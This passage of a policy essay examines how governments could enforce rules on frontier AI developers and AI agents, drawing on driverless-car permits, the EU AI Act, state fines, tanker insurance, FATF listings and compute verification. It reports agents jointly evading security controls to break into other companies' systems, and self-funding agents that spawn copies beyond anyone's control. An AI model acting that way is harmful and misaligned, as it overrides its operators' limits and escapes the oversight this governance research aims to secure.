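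The cars also cannot work without the state's roads, where California police can stop and impound them. A registry that revokes an AI agent's credential, by contrast, depends on banks and cloud providers to check it. A copy of Waymo's software would be useless without a suitable car, and that car would also need a permit.

Coming back under a new name would take a company a long time, because the 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it can apply to run a commercial service. This requirement works like the re-entry cost in Gatta and colleagues' model, but a company cannot pay a fee to avoid it.

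The DMV could act without first winning a lawsuit because it can suspend a permit when it finds an unreasonable risk. The company then has to show that it has fixed the problem. A prosecutor seeking a fine, by contrast, has to prove a violation while the company continues operating. This difference in the burden of proof may explain the DMV's speed better than anything about the cars.

The DMV's power to act quickly was not enough in the Cruise case. It took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, mostly because it did not know what had happened. If another agency had not told it, Cruise's cars might have kept running for much longer.

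The developers of the most capable AI models resemble Waymo in some of these respects. They are few, well known and rich, and most run their models in data centres they own or rent. But many governments have not issued them permits that could be revoked.

### The European power to recall a model

The European Union has the broadest powers of this kind outside China. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Providers have had to comply with rules on documentation and copyright since 2 August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

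The European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. They work in stages:

1. The Commission can demand documents from the provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code.
2. It may discuss the problem with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
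3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers that break the rules or give false information, whether on purpose or through negligence.

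Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall so far, so it is unclear how long one would take. The discussions, evidence and appeals could easily take months, whereas California took less than a week.

A recall would work well against a model that runs only on its provider's servers, because the provider can turn off access for European customers. It would have much less effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

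### Fines in three American states

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

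New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, and it banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the lower fines before signing the act.

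Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these laws creates a revocable licence for frontier models.

A $1 million fine is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to bring in each maximum fine at that rate.

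| Law | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

Suppose a developer of this size has promised in its safety framework to finish certain tests before it releases a model, and the new model would increase its revenue by a tenth. Each day of testing then costs it about $18.5 million in sales. After 80 minutes, the lost sales exceed the $1 million fine, so the fine could not deter it from skipping the tests even if officials were certain to find out. These figures are for revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but the fine would still be too small after allowing for costs.

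At the same rate of revenue, the European maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which is a serious threat. But the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover, which makes it a weak penalty for a company that grows twelvefold in a year. Anthropic took in only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 would be much smaller.

Besides leading to a fine, a proven violation could put off a developer's customers and investors and help anyone suing the company. Those losses probably matter more to a famous developer than the fine does, but they depend on the public finding out.

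So far the public has mostly learned about incidents from the companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether any incident in SB 53's first year met the threshold for reporting, including an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer who described the attack as hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together to get round security controls and break into other companies' systems. If developers did not have to report that, both the penalty under the law and the chance of receiving one are low. Illinois's audits should help, although an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may be reluctant to report bad news.

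### China's register of AI services

China comes closest to requiring a permit. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, these rules cover most chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

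Officials can order a company to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. They can also ask other bodies to block services from abroad. The regulator reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025. Apple also helped enforce the scheme by removing more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect.

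The Chinese system shows that a government can make registration a condition of reaching the public and enforce it against thousands of products. It offers less evidence about safety, because the assessments largely concern political content and other banned speech. The rules also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

American politicians considered licensing frontier AI before they considered the disclosure laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September.

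Enthusiasm for licensing soon faded. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the attorney general sue them, though it would not have required a licence. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again that September with a bill to fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part in federal testing. Congress did not pass it, and the states turned to transparency rules.

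By the autumn of 2026 the power to stop a model was under discussion again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A separate House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody had formally introduced the House draft by early December. If Congress passed it as written, it could override parts of the state laws described above before anyone had tested them.

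### Amodei's plan and two California bills

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI's benefits are too great to delay.

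If officials block a model's training, there are no copies to recall, but they have to judge a model they cannot test. Their evidence would be earlier models, the developer's forecasts and the amount of compute, and a developer about to lose billions of dollars would dispute all of it. California's DMV had more direct evidence when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, because it had video of a crash.

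Anthropic has taken some first steps voluntarily, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. A voluntary delay shows that the company can slow down, but it can reverse the decision without forfeiting anything, and its competitors do not have to follow.

Two bills introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would turn some of these ideas into law. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by placing state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident, much as the DMV can act before hearing objections.

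SB 27, a bill from Senator Josh Becker, contains a compute quota. From April 2027, the largest developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model for this work. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank.

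Unlike a fixed quota, a percentage cap lets a developer comply without cutting research, by buying more chips for other uses. Suppose the cap is 40 per cent and a developer uses 600,000 of its million chips for research. It could cut research to 400,000 chips, or keep all 600,000 and buy another 500,000 to serve customers, because 600,000 is 40 per cent of 1.5 million. Chips are scarce and expensive, so having to buy more would still slow it down for a while, but the richest developers could do it first.

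Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but have several criticisms of it. Its two limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could do its research with smaller models, which are improving quickly. The developer could also leave the research to start-ups that the cap does not cover. Each developer could choose how to measure its computation, and no independent party would have to verify its reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

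The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each violation and each day. The percentage is also blank, and it matters more than any other part of the penalty. If it were zero, a violation of the cap would cost Anthropic up to $1 million a day, which it earns in eight minutes. At 1 per cent of its revenue over the past year, a single day's violation could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

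### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

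The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford hundreds of people to deal with regulators and a new company cannot. If the government blocked a newcomer's training run because it was risky, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. The leading developers also know the most about testing models, so they would probably have a lot of influence over the tests that everyone had to pass.

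In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) defends the California bills, arguing that their important restrictions apply only to frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage compared with smaller companies. This is a good argument where small companies are concerned, because SB 27's cap would apply only to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in a year, and no ordinary start-up comes near that. During a waiting period, smaller competitors could use the newest models for research while the companies that made them could not.

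The reply is weaker for a company that wants to catch up with the leaders. It would eventually have to cross the threshold, and the cap would then allow it much less research than a rival with ten times as many chips. The effect on competition therefore depends particularly on whether a limit is a percentage or a fixed amount, and on how much freedom officials have to decide who may train. Anthropic would benefit from some versions of the rules, which is a good reason for somebody else to write them, though it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

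The number of companies with a Californian permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, and Waymo dominates the commercial service. Strict permits may have contributed, but the cost of the technology seems a more likely explanation, because a company could get this permit fairly easily and GM gave up after spending $10 billion.

### No compulsory insurance for frontier developers

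No law appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance or post a bond, and no pending bill in Congress or a state legislature seems to propose it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 rely on disclosure, audits and fines after the event. SB 27 would let officials set a minimum amount of compute for safety work, but a developer would use that compute for its own research and could not forfeit it. Some developers buy insurance voluntarily.

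The nearest precedent is a law that the European Parliament requested in October 2020. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and required them to have liability insurance. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. When the European Commission proposed its own directive on AI liability in 2022, it left out compulsory insurance and planned to reconsider it later. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

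Applying California's $5 million guarantee for driverless cars to AI developers would achieve little. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A $5 million guarantee would cover 0.5% of $1 billion in damage. Paying $5 million would not noticeably affect Anthropic's finances, and the company could probably pay $1 billion.

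An insurance requirement would make more difference to developers with less money. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves the developers least able to pay for a disaster with the fewest obligations. A company with $100 million in revenue and a capable open-weight model could cause a billion dollars of damage and go bankrupt, and by then regulators would have no service to suspend.

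## What enforcement across borders requires

A regulator can suspend a service only where it has authority, and an operator can easily spread one agent's business over several countries. Suppose an operator lives in country A and rents servers in country B. The operator's agent is registered in country C, where it poses as a supplier and takes 40,000 dollars from a shop. C's registrar revokes the registration. A week later the operator registers the agent in country D under a new name and resumes running it on the same servers in B.

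The table shows what someone would have to do in each country for a bond, a quota or a credential to make a difference.

| Country | Bond | Compute quota | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the operator lives | Courts enforce C's judgment if the bond is too small | Officials add up the operator's use at home and abroad | Officials confirm who the operator is |
| B, where the agent runs | The provider keeps the logs that prove the fraud | The provider measures use and can cut it off | The provider stops hosting agents that C has struck off |
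| C, where the victim is | Officials hold the money where they can reach it | C has nothing to withhold unless the operator uses its chips | The registrar revokes the registration and banks check it |
| D, where the operator registers again | The registrar demands a new bond | Providers report use to the same body as those in B | The registrar finds the revocation and refuses |

C can use the bond without help from abroad if it required the operator to deposit the money with a bank in C. A bond of 60,000 dollars is enough for C to repay the shop's entire 40,000 dollar loss. If the bond is only 5,000 dollars, the shop has to pursue the other 35,000 in A's courts.

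The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, under which members enforce each other's civil judgments, might not help the shop. For harm outside a contract, it covers only injury and damage to physical property, and the act that caused the harm must have taken place in the country that gave the judgment. This agent took money, and it acted from servers in B. The convention also excludes administrative matters, so it would not oblige D to respect C's revocation. Registrars could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring operators to agree to arbitration when they register. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, and their courts generally enforce arbitration awards made abroad.

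C's investigators also need the logs in B. A group that President Obama appointed to review American intelligence reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, members can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request, but this helps only if the provider still has the data when C asks.

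D's registrar can refuse the operator only if it knows who the operator is. Many companies in the financial markets have a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, which stays the same in every country. Registries could use this code for AI operators too, but people who operate alone seldom have one, and an operator who registers through a cousin would still get past the check.

An agent that needs a registration in C may need none in D, because jurisdictions differ in how they define the models their rules cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define which general-purpose models are covered. Fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself.

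The provider in B has no duty to act on C's decision unless B's law creates one. It might still drop the operator for breaking its terms of service, but only if it hears about the fraud and believes the report.

If none of the other three countries helps, C can still order its own banks and payment companies to refuse any agent without a registration that C accepts. This would keep the renamed agent away from C's bank customers but leave everyone else exposed.

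### Insurance certificates for oil tankers

Oil shipping has relied on a similar check for half a century. A tanker may belong to a company in one country that owns nothing else, fly the flag of a second country and pollute the beaches of a third. After the Torrey Canyon spilled its cargo off Cornwall in 1967, the British government could serve a writ on the owner only by sending a lawyer to attach it to the mast of a sister ship that had stopped in Singapore.

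The spill led to the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, which governments agreed in 1969 and revised in 1992. It works like this:

1. A tanker's owner is liable for pollution even if nobody was careless, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. The owner's liability normally has a limit, which rises with the size of the ship.
2. A ship that carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee up to that limit.
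3. The flag state, which is the country where the owner has registered the ship, checks the insurance and issues a certificate. If that country has not joined the convention, any member may issue one.
4. Members must make sure that every such tanker entering or leaving their ports has cover, whatever flag it flies.
5. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and courts in all member countries must recognise the judgment unless there was fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond.

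This solves much of the four-country problem. The victims have a solvent company to sue, the judgment can be enforced in more than 140 countries, and a port can turn away an owner who has no certificate. The certificate works like a credential backed by a surety bond, and ports are the relying parties.

The cover is limited. For ships between 5,000 and 140,000 gross tons, the formula is

limit = 4.51 million + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000)

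in special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. A tanker of 80,000 gross tons, a typical size for one that can carry a million barrels, needs cover of about 52 million units, or a little over $70 million. A separate international fund, which companies that import oil pay for, brings the total available to 203 million units, or about $280 million. The fund also pays when an owner has neither insurance nor money. An AI scheme could copy this by charging large buyers of compute for a victims' fund.

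The system depends on honest flag states because members have to accept each other's certificates. If a member doubts that an insurer can pay, it can only ask the issuing country for talks.

### Tankers that change flags

The "shadow fleet" carries oil for sanctioned countries, above all Russia, and consists mostly of old tankers with hidden owners. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), which summarises an opinion piece from the trade press, gives an estimate of about 1,000 ships, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tankers.

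Some of these ships have worthless insurance papers. In 2025 Norway's financial regulator acted against Ro Marine, a firm that had no licence to sell insurance, after journalists found its documents on shadow-fleet tankers. A port official who sees such a document has to find out whether the company that issued it could pay for a spill.

Many shipowners have done what the operator did in country D. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) tracked ships in Russia's shadow fleet as they moved from one register to another. The owners first used open registers, which accept foreign owners for low fees and with few checks. After Western governments put pressure on those registers, Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned ships and Panama removed almost two-thirds of its own. The European Union and Britain also imposed sanctions on a company that runs registers for other countries,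 including the Comoros.

Many ships then sailed under false flags, claiming a registration they did not have. According to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026), the number of falsely flagged shadow-fleet ships peaked at 101 in October 2025. European navies and coastguards began detaining them, and by the end of June 2026 the number had fallen to 45.

But many of the ships moved to Russia's own register. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined it, and 87 per cent of them were already under sanctions. More than half had flown at least one false flag after the sanctions began. Only three ships joined in June 2026, but 86 more joined between July and early October, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data cited in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026).

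A ship with a real Russian registration is better protected from boarding than one with a false registration. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. A European naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 on these grounds in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026 and confirmed that it was stateless. The law treats a stateless ship much as Rajagopalan suggests treating an unregistered agent.

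Pressure therefore worked on the Comoros and Barbados, but the ships just moved to a country that could ignore it. Similarly, C could probably persuade country D to deregister the operator if D were small and wanted access to C's banks. But if D were a major power that found the operator useful, C could do little except keep the agent out.

*IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, counted 587 ships flying false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April. Criminals have built websites for registries that do not exist, and some ships claim to come from countries that have no international register.

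A digital credential is much harder to forge than a ship's papers, because the relying party can check the issuer's signature. The relying party still needs a list of genuine issuers, or a criminal could set up a fake registry and sign credentials with it. For electronic passports, the International Civil Aviation Organization runs a shared directory of the keys that border officers need to check each country's signatures. A directory for AI registries could work the same way.

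### A wreck off Oman

The Caroline Bezengi was a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil to India. It got into trouble off Yemen in June 2026, after what shipping sources thought was an explosion, and ran aground in an Omani nature reserve on 30 June. By August the oil had reached the mainland.

Almost every protection in the system failed. The registered owner had dissolved, the flag registry had disowned the ship, and no recognised Western insurer covered it. MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026), a Reuters report, says the international compensation fund would not pay for the clean-up because it was treating the incident as an act of war. *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026) reports that, as of 11 August, Oman was largely paying for the response itself. FleetLeaks puts the likely cost at $200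 million to $500 million.

A sanctioned Russian insurer, AlfaStrakhovanie, then reportedly began paying for the salvage, but the crews needed a sanctions waiver before they could accept its money (Sellers, 2026, *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*). A country that cuts off an AI operator should avoid the same mistake by letting the operator and its insurer keep paying victims.

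The exception for acts of war might have excused a properly insured ship too, but the case still exposes a gap in port checks. The ship was sailing from Russia to India and had no reason to enter an Omani port, so Oman had no opportunity to ask for its certificate. An AI agent can likewise harm people in a country where it has no account or customers, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers, and checks by that country's banks would not stop it.

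### Listing uncooperative countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on whole countries. It sets standards, reviews how well countries follow them, and updates two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. For those on the "black list", FATF tells other countries to make extra checks or, in the worst cases, to restrict financial dealings. In October 2025 the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

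FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists put pressure on countries because banks find customers from listed countries riskier and more expensive to serve. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of the listing from that of the problems that led to it, but even a much smaller effect would worry a finance minister.

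A similar body for AI could list countries that give new registrations to operators that other countries have struck off. Suppose country D sells 2,000 such registrations a year at 500 dollars each, for a total of a million dollars. If D's GDP is two billion dollars, a fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP would be 152 million dollars. An AI list would cost D less than that unless banks and cloud providers also acted on it, but even a small fraction of that loss would outweigh the million dollars from registrations.

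FATF's record with large countries is less encouraging. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list in the following two and a half years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. The lists also become political. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan's weaknesses may have justified the listing anyway, but a country that hears a rival take credit for its punishment will find it hard to trust the process.

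### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to press countries to regulate AI. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government met an agreed standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

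Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from that country cannot start new services to the United States, even if they are safe. This gives airlines a reason to press their government for better regulation.

In the four-country case, D would risk its certification by registering the operator again. If D lost its certification, every AI company there might lose foreign customers, so D's honest companies would want a strict registrar. The international body would have to assess about 200 countries instead of millions of agents. Like suspending a model's registration, withdrawing a country's certification punishes people who did nothing wrong, but it affects the whole country.

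The import ban would also be hard to apply as written. So many companies now use AI that a ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains could cover most of a country's exports. Customs officers could not tell whether an uncertified model had helped design a shoe. A ban on only AI services and chips would be more practical, but weaker against a country that sells neither. Most countries do need to buy chips, however, and American export controls have shown that a supplier can at least make chips scarce.

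No such organisation exists. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid some of the rules by placing a project under its defence ministry.

### Checking a limit on compute

A certificate or treaty that limits compute needs a way to check whether countries comply. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible checks by how much access they need. A country can look for a rival's hidden data centres without permission, using satellite images, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. With permission, it can send inspectors to data centres and chip factories. Other checks would require changing the chips themselves so that they report their location or the work they do.

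*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how records could support an inspection. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would record the whole run in enough detail to show how it had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to match them to a run it had declared. They would also track chip sales so nobody could collect many chips outside the system.

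Inspectors could then test the record by repeating parts of the run it describes. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment, while using roughly 6 per cent of the run's computing. The results would have to match closely but not necessarily exactly, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. A developer might hide small changes within that margin.

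In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods that they think could eventually let states verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. The methods include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and programmes for interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. A country that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others. However, many of the technologies do not exist yet or need testing against serious attacks.

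The table gives a rough idea of which checks are ready.

| Check | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | In use |
| Customs and sales records | How many chips a country has bought | In use, with large gaps |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are in place | Feasible, but countries have not agreed to them |
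| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Early prototypes |
| Repeating parts of a training record | Whether a run matches its declaration | Research |
| Tamper-resistant chips that enforce rules | Whether chips stay within a limit | Probably years away |

An agreement that started with the first three checks could probably detect a secret site with 100,000 chips. It would be much less reliable at detecting one with 1,000 H100s, because a site that size needs little more than a megawatt of power, no more than many factories use. Enforcing training caps as low as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the unfinished technologies or inspectors with very wide access.

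These methods are also meant for states and large developers. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, while the operator in country A may need only a few. To limit that operator, the countries would have to combine the usage records of ordinary cloud providers, which is technically easier but requires sharing information about millions of customers.

### Agents with no identifiable operator

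The four-country case assumes that an operator exists and that country A can find it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, examine AI systems for which this may not be true. They describe six parts of a system that people can take out of any one company's control: the model, its training, the computing power, the identity behind it, its ownership, and the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, memory and limits.

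Someone could build an agent from an open-weight model and an open-source harness, then run it on machines rented through an open market such as Akash or io.net, where software matches buyers with anyone who has spare chips. Some of these machines can run a program without letting even their owner see what it is doing. The agent could hold its own cryptocurrency and spend its earnings on more computing. In an experiment called Spore.fun, agents issued their own tokens and started new agents when the tokens' total value passed a threshold.

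Hu and Rong distinguish two problems that this causes. There may be nobody to hold responsible, which they call the accountability gap. Or the authorities may identify who is responsible, but that person cannot change or stop the system, which they call the incapacitation gap. Their example is Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running on Ethereum.

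Training can escape a quota in a similar way. Hu and Rong cite Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained together over the public internet. If 1,000 volunteers each contributed eight H100s, they would have 8,000 chips in total, but each site would stay below the limit of 16 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their combined work would still count towards that draft's cap on training, but enforcing the cap would require identifying the participants and adding up their work.

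Since rules addressed to people can fail in both ways, Hu and Rong want to build more of the rules into the infrastructure. For example, an open compute market could accept only agents that had locked up a stake. The market would not need to know who owned an agent, and software could take the stake after proving a breach. Bonds can work better than compute quotas or credentials when owners are anonymous, as long as the agent is trying to get something from a market that requires a bond. They have the same limits here as on Ethereum, where slashing works for contradictory signatures but not for bad advice.

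The people who design such rules would have a great deal of power. Hu and Rong therefore say that the rules need legitimate authority, that users must be able to see and contest them, and that the designers must not be able to dominate everyone else. They regard democratic control over the designers as the main political problem. A practical problem is that anyone can copy an open-source market and remove the rule about stakes.

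Hu and Rong's argument is strongest for an agent that already has money and needs nothing from anyone outside such markets. Most agents still need ordinary customers, websites or currency exchanges, which can refuse them. The American government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 and lifted them in 2025. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the sanctions led to a large and lasting fall in its use but did not end it. An agent that sells a service could become unable to pay for its computing if it lost most of its customers. Losing customers would matter less to an agent whose purpose was to cause damage.

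### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have started to discuss common rules for advanced AI, but not yet rules that would stop the operator in the example. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting where governments and companies agreed to the Paris Call. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

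In the declaration, the governments recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The developers promise to have a way to shut down any model operations "within their control", which leaves out copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

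Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He also said that the companies that build AI systems must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

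Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, announced on 30 November that he wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion.

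The G20 is a promising place to negotiate because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it, but they would all have to agree. The American government has so far preferred a lighter approach. In September President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

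The British, French and UN initiatives, as announced, include no bond, compute quota or duty to respect another country's revocation. Incident reporting could still be a first step, because country D's registrar cannot refuse an operator for what it did in country C unless the registrar learns about it.

### Sovereignty, rivalry and abuse

A country that agrees to enforce foreign revocations lets other governments help decide who may do business on its territory. Small countries have particular reason to worry, because they would probably be asked to enforce far more revocations than they issued. At the summit in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of chips for countries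 with little computing power. A government that gained access to such a pool might be more willing to accept rules about who could use it.

The tanker convention suggests a reasonable compromise on sovereignty. Its members agreed in advance which country's courts would decide a case, and they may refuse to recognise a judgment if it was obtained by fraud or the defendant had no fair chance to respond. An AI agreement could let a member country ignore a revocation on the same grounds. The country would give up the right to dispute the facts but could still insist on a fair procedure.

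Rivalry between the great powers makes compute limits especially difficult. Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips, and neither would want the other's inspectors near its best models. Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. From 1988, under a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But it is harder for inspectors to tell what a chip is computing than to count missiles, and businesses in both countries also rely on chips, which was not true of missiles.

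The last objection is that governments would use revocation against foreign competitors. If C has a struggling AI company, its registrar could strike off a successful rival from A on weak evidence, and automatic recognition would then shut that rival out of every member country. In the simulated town, the dishonest host upheld all its false reports against the other organisations because it was both judge and record keeper. Interpol has had a similar problem with red notices, which ask police worldwide to find and detain a suspect. Some governments have requested them for political opponents, and Interpol now reviews requests before circulating them.

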